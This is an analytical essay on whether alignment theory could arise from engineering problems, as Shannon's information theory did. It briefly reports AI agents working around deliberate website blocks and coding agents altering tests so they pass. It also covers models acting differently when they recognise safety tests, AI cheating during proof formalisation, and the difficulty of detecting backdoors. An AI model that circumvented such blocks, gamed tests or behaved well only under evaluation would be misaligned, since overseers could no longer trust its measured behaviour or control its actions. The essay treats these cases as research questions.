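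MacDermott and colleagues' measure can at least describe the behaviour. Suppose an agent meets ten blocked pages, can only stop or work around each block, and works around eight. It scores 0.19 nats per decision for both "get the page" and "respect the block", because the two goals are exact opposites here and the score doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing a goal or acting against it. Putting a minus sign on the second score fixes this. But the measure still can't distinguish an agent that wants the page regardless from one that takes the block for a technical fault. Researchers could find out by adding a notice that the block is deliberate and checking whether the workarounds stop.

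There is evidence that an agent's behavior depends on how it interprets its situation. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was taking a test did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the test was for changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

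A useful theory would have to distinguish a restriction, which somebody wants the agent to respect, from a mere obstacle. Both can produce the same error message, and an agent that gave up at every broken link would be useless. The owner of a paid database would object to a way around the payment page, while the owner of a crashed server might be glad of another route to the data. The theory would also have to define whose objections count, since the user, the developer and the website's owner may disagree. And it would have to treat stopping as a success when there is no permitted way to finish the task.

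First-principles research had reached part of this problem long before the incidents. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues asked how to design an agent that would let its operators switch it off, and found that none of the proposals they examined did everything they wanted. But an off switch has a known owner and a clear meaning, whereas Claude was dealing with limits set by strangers, sometimes with only a refusal to explain them. Thinking about diamonds seems unlikely to have led anyone to that difficulty. Researchers at Anthropic have described their case studies of other misbehaviour as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", and the URL shortener incidents could serve theorists in the same way.

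With such definitions, a theorist could ask how well any agent could possibly do, as Shannon did for communication. Suppose half of all blocks are deliberate, and the words "access denied" appear on 90% of the deliberate ones and 20% of the accidental ones. The best rule is to stop when the words appear and continue otherwise, which is wrong 15% of the time. No agent can do better from the message alone, however intelligent it is. To do better, it would have to look for more evidence or ask somebody, or websites would have to make their refusals clearer, as a sender chooses signals that the receiver can tell apart. This example uses elementary statistics and invented percentages, but developers could measure the real ones in their agents' logs.

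## Is Shannon's case a fair model for alignment research?

Shannon's career shows that a general theory can come out of an engineering problem, but not how often this happens or whether alignment resembles telephony in the ways that mattered.

### Steam engines, howling amplifiers and pure logic

In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had once steered Shannon towards genetics, wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that shaped American research policy for decades. Bush sharply separated basic research, which aims at understanding, from applied research, which aims at use. Donald Stokes objected in *Pasteur's Quadrant* that one researcher can pursue both aims. His model was Louis Pasteur, who helped distillers find out why their vats went sour and went on to lay the foundations of microbiology. Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP* names the other figures in Stokes's scheme as Niels Bohr,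 who wanted to understand nature, and Thomas Edison, who wanted to solve practical problems. The Roots of Progress, a blog, calls the two motives "discovery" and "invention".

Stokes classified research by the researcher's motive, and Shannon gave different accounts of his. But the question of how much information a noisy line can carry mattered for both basic understanding and practical use, so his theory belongs in the same category as Pasteur's work, even if he cared about only one of the two.

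Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, is a close parallel. In 1824 he asked whether engineers could go on improving steam engines forever. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser to the boiler. If another engine got more work out of the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the boiler and still have work to spare. That would be perpetual motion, so no engine can beat the ideal one, whatever its design. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

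1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

where both temperatures count from absolute zero. With a boiler at 160°C and a condenser at 40°C this is 28%, and an inventor who claims 40% is wrong. Carnot thought heat was an indestructible fluid. Physicists took another quarter of a century to correct this, but the existence of a limit survived the correction.

Nyquist provides another case, from Bell Labs itself. Harold Black had found in 1927 that an amplifier distorts much less if it subtracts a little of its output from its input. If an amplifier multiplies a signal by 10,000 and a hundredth of the output is fed back, the overall gain is 10,000 ÷ 101, or about 99. If the tubes age and the 10,000 falls to 5,000, the overall gain is still about 98. But the returning signal arrives slightly late. At some frequencies the delay turns subtraction into addition, and the amplifier may howl. In 1932 Nyquist showed how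 to predict this by measuring the strength and delay of the returning signal at each frequency and drawing the results as a curve. An amplifier that is stable without feedback stays stable with it as long as the curve doesn't wind around one particular point. Engineers later applied the same test to autopilots and chemical plants.

Other theories did not come out of engineering problems. Turing defined computation in 1936 to answer a question in logic, whether some mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. George Boole published his algebra in 1854 as an account of the laws of thought, and Shannon applied it to relays 83 years later. So Shannon's first success depended on work that Boole had not done for engineering.

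### Studies that counted

Anyone can pick examples to suit either view. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense tried counting cases instead. Its study, Project Hindsight, searched 20 weapon systems and major pieces of equipment for ideas that their predecessors had not used. Teams of specialists traced these ideas back, mostly over about 20 years, and identified 710 events, each a new idea and the work that tested it. About 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from research with no application in view.

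The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, sponsored a study that reached the opposite conclusion. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations, some back to the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). About 70% of the key events were research without a practical mission, 20% research with one, and 10% development.

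The length of time each study covered can explain only part of the disagreement, though people often cite it as the reason. In the TRACES cases, 70% of the research without a mission was complete 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the research with a mission. A study that looked back only 20 years would have missed most of the research without a mission. But out of every 100 events in TRACES, it would still have found 21 of research without a mission, about 12 of research with one, and at most 10 of development. The share without a mission would have fallen from 70% to about 48%, still far above 0.3%.

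The choice of cases must account for much of the rest. A weapon system contains hundreds of small improvements, whereas the electron microscope is a single invention with obvious roots in physics. Hindsight also left out any science that the older systems had already used, however important it was. Both studies gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor, one of the few scientific events in Hindsight, counted for as much as a better valve.

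In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones published an analysis of 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers, rather than a few chosen cases. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. *Beyond Patents*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes their finding that 61% of patents lead back to a paper and 80% of papers with at least one citation lead forward to a patent. The distance was typically two to four steps. Patent citations mainly serve to define what the inventor can legally claim, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper or even read it.

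A more basic limitation for alignment is that all three studies measure how much science goes into useful inventions. Shannon's case raises the reverse question of how often trouble with a machine leads to a general theory. Answering it would require a list of engineering problems that looked likely to produce a theory, including those that never did. I know of no standard study that has compiled such a list.

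### What people mean

Even if Shannon's path were common, alignment might be the wrong sort of problem for it. Shannon could call meaning irrelevant because a person sits at each end of a telephone line. If the caller says "meet me at the bank", the listener works out which bank, and the line only has to deliver the words. An AI agent has to work out what the words mean and act on them. If a user asks a coding agent to make the tests pass and it alters the tests instead of fixing the code, it has received every word correctly but hasn't done what the user wanted.

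A theorist can still take people's preferences as given without explaining what lies behind them, much as Shannon let the user supply a measure of distortion. Economists have worked this way for decades, and Aaron Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, begins with their results. Suppose three people rank three answers. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best it can do is score all three equally, which predicts an even split on each pair when the real split is two to one.

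Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, also on Roth's list, generalises the difficulty. It covers rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If a rule always follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then it must always copy the ranking of one fixed person. Like Shannon's capacity, this is a limit on what any method can do, and it concerns what people want.

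So an alignment theory can set meaning aside, but this creates a problem Shannon didn't have. The recorded preferences cover only the outputs people have compared. A developer who optimises beyond those outputs relies on a reward model's predictions, and over-optimisation begins where those predictions are wrong.

### Noise that adapts

Thermal noise doesn't depend on the message, but an AI system can learn during training which mistakes its judges make. Shannon's work on ciphers dealt with an enemy who adapts, so this difference doesn't rule out a theory, though it does change the limits, sometimes drastically.

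A line that flips a quarter of its digits at random can carry 0.189 bits per digit. If an adversary who knows the code chooses which quarter to flip, the rate that a sender can guarantee falls to zero, although the number of errors is the same. This is because any large set of codewords includes two that differ in at most about half of their digits. The adversary can flip half of those differing digits, at most about a quarter of the block, and the receiver then cannot tell which of the two codewords was sent.

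The sender and receiver can restore the original rate if they share a random key that the adversary doesn't have. The sender uses the key to shuffle the digits and invert some of them before transmission. The adversary then no longer knows which flips would do the most harm, so the errors are effectively random and the line can carry 0.189 bits again.

Overseers could try something similar by making checks that a system can't predict or recognise. It is doubtful that they can keep such checks secret from a frontier system. Hsu and Arnesen found that agents' behaviour changed when they learned what a test was for, and a system that can spot a test can behave well during it and misbehave at other times. Still, this is more useful than having no theory, because developers can measure how often a system recognises its tests.

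### Laws that might not last

The formula for thermal noise held as the telephone network grew, but a larger AI model may do things that no smaller one did. Jacob Steinhardt's essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022) uses the term "emergence" for differences in kind that result from an increase in scale alone. A theory based on today's models could therefore fail on the next ones, when people need it most.

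Some of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes 2023 work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who looked at 29 measures of performance and found that apparent leaps disappeared under measures that treated small models more fairly. Suppose three successively larger models get each digit of a ten-digit answer right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. If only a perfect answer counts, their scores are 0.6%, 11% and 60%, which looks like a sudden new ability. A theorist can still predict the smooth per-digit accuracy, but that helps an overseer less, because an attack that needs ten correct steps also works only when all ten are correct.

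Emergence can even make a theory easier. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use the word as complexity scientists do, for cases where a few higher-level variables can replace a huge number of details. For example, the power of the noise in a wire depends only on temperature and bandwidth, not on what each electron is doing. Nobody knows whether large models have variables like these that matter for safety.

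Steinhardt also argues that findings about neural networks often last longer than one would expect. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a network misidentifies them. Networks had changed a great deal by 2022, but as far as he knew they all still had this weakness, and the same partial remedy worked. He compares this to the "phage group" of biologists, who studied viruses that attack bacteria because they were the simplest things available. Much of what they found turned out to apply to humans. One reader objected that biologists already knew a lot about humans, so they knew what to look for, whereas nobody has examined a superhuman AI system. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to theories that start from first principles.

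Telephone engineers' law of noise didn't last either. Optical fibre carries light at around 200 trillion hertz, where there is almost no thermal noise, and most of the noise comes from the random emission of light in the amplifiers. Shannon's coding theorem still applies because it takes the channel's probabilities as an input. An alignment theory could likewise take as inputs quantities that developers measure for each new model. They would have to measure these before relying on the model, and a model that behaves differently under test than in use would make the measurements unreliable.

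### Twenty years or one

Shannon's paper came 20 years after Nyquist's law of noise, and it took engineers another 45 years to find codes that came close to Shannon's limit. Alignment researchers may have far less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

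Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4%. Extrapolating the recent trend in the share of Anthropic's research done by AI points to late 2027, while extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up points to mid-2028. The median date was February 2027 in the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate.

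These dates are uncertain. The forecasters published quickly and said there might be errors in the modelling, and several of their methods draw on data from one company. In August the same group had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasts had hardly moved. The group has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Progress in 2026 was then faster than their model had predicted. But even if the forecasts are wrong by five years, alignment researchers would have a fraction of the time that telephone engineers had.

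One answer is that a theory can help before it is complete. Shannon's limit was useful in 1948, before good codes existed, and a single reliable test for one kind of deception would be useful now. Telephone engineers could work without a theory because a bad line only meant bad calls, and they could replace the line the following year. Developers who hand over research to a misaligned system may not get a second attempt. The other answer is to take more time. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they treat the date as one people can still change.

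### When proofs become cheap

AI might also shorten the work itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. If theory can advance that fast, fitting twenty years of it into one doesn't sound absurd.

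Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that in the new algorithm the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n ÷ √(log n). Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler proofs.

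The algorithm has no obvious use, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the programs people already use for such problems. But it removed the support for many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this task is hard", though the tasks may still be hard. Theorems about oversight often have the same form. For example, a proof that nobody can feasibly detect a certain backdoor assumes that some problem is hard to solve, and AI systems may now be the ones to overturn that assumption.

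In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture on the same day. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that there is none for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports these proofs and a new algorithm for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. Three computer scientists published the algorithm but credited an AI system with the main ideas. Their own work was to check, simplify and clarify them.

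In each of these cases, people had stated the exact question years or decades earlier. Shannon's hardest work came before he had stated his, when even his colleague McMillan couldn't tell what theorem he was trying to prove. Once Shannon had defined capacity, a modern AI system might have quickly supplied the proof and filled the gaps that Doob complained about. It would probably have saved even more time in the engineers' 45-year search for codes, since anyone can measure how far a code falls short of the limit. It is much less clear that it would have suggested defining capacity in the first place.

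Proof-checking software doesn't settle this either, because a program such as Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definitions describe anything in the world. If somebody defines "safe" badly, Lean will accept a flawless proof that an unsafe system is safe. Translation into Lean also gives an AI system a chance to cheat, and the small models trained by Anwar and colleagues learned to do so. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow suggested that once software checked the proofs, referees could concentrate on whether the model and the theorem were worth publishing.

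It is easier to judge definitions by their consequences, as Shannon judged entropy, when proofs take little effort. A theorist can now propose ten definitions of, say, a restriction and ask an AI system what follows from each. But OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted in October, so a failure to prove a result from a definition is weak evidence that the definition is bad. Somebody also has to decide which consequences would matter in a real system.

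AI systems can invent new concepts when a proof requires them. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career. In messages that Aaronson published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said that the proof used a completely new and bizarre code and that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI. The system could check that the code was good by whether the proof worked, but a definition of agency has to be tested against how agents behave.

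Unreadable proofs are a particular problem for alignment because people want to know why they can trust a system. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be heavenly for people with vision because AI could check and carry out their ideas. Fortnow still doubts that AI will find the new techniques needed for P versus NP on its own, and in December he told readers of *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) not to expect this soon. He admits, however, that he also failed to foresee that AI would be finding proofs by now.

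### Where researchers think the work should start

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether theory can come out of engineering problems, without much reference to Shannon. Steinhardt divided them into an Engineering camp, which studies existing systems and their problems, and a Philosophy camp, which reasons about much more advanced systems, often with thought experiments like Soares's diamond-making computer. He began mostly in the Engineering camp and came to think that most machine-learning researchers underrate Philosophy, and that its supporters underrate data. Asked how to weigh the two when making predictions, he guessed that his field's default was 95% data and 5% philosophy, and recommended something closer to half and half. When a reader pointed out that he had offered no evidence that philosophers were better at predicting sudden changes, he replied that he didn't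 think either approach was inferior.

In slides for a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson argued that a science needs data or a clear mathematical theory to make progress, because researchers need an external way to find out when they are wrong. He thought alignment had had neither until very recently. Shannon had both, since he could prove his theorems and engineers could measure the noise.

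In late 2025, researchers disagreed about how thoroughly they should try to understand neural networks. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer them. It would start from problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first, and judge each method by whether it helped with a measurable task. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had earlier measured over-optimisation, defended the more ambitious goal of working out how networks function. He argued that real understanding is more likely to remain useful when a new kind of system brings new problems.

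Nanda's team has the better case if the forecasts for 2027 are roughly right, because a method that catches one kind of cheating next month is more useful than a theory that arrives too late. But a team that stops whenever a method works well enough could also stop where Tuller did, with a good formula and no theorem. Gao's group at least has a way to find out when it is wrong. The group trained small models in which most connections were zero, and picked out the few parts that determine, for instance, whether a piece of text in a Python program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then disabled the rest of the network to test whether those parts could do the job alone.
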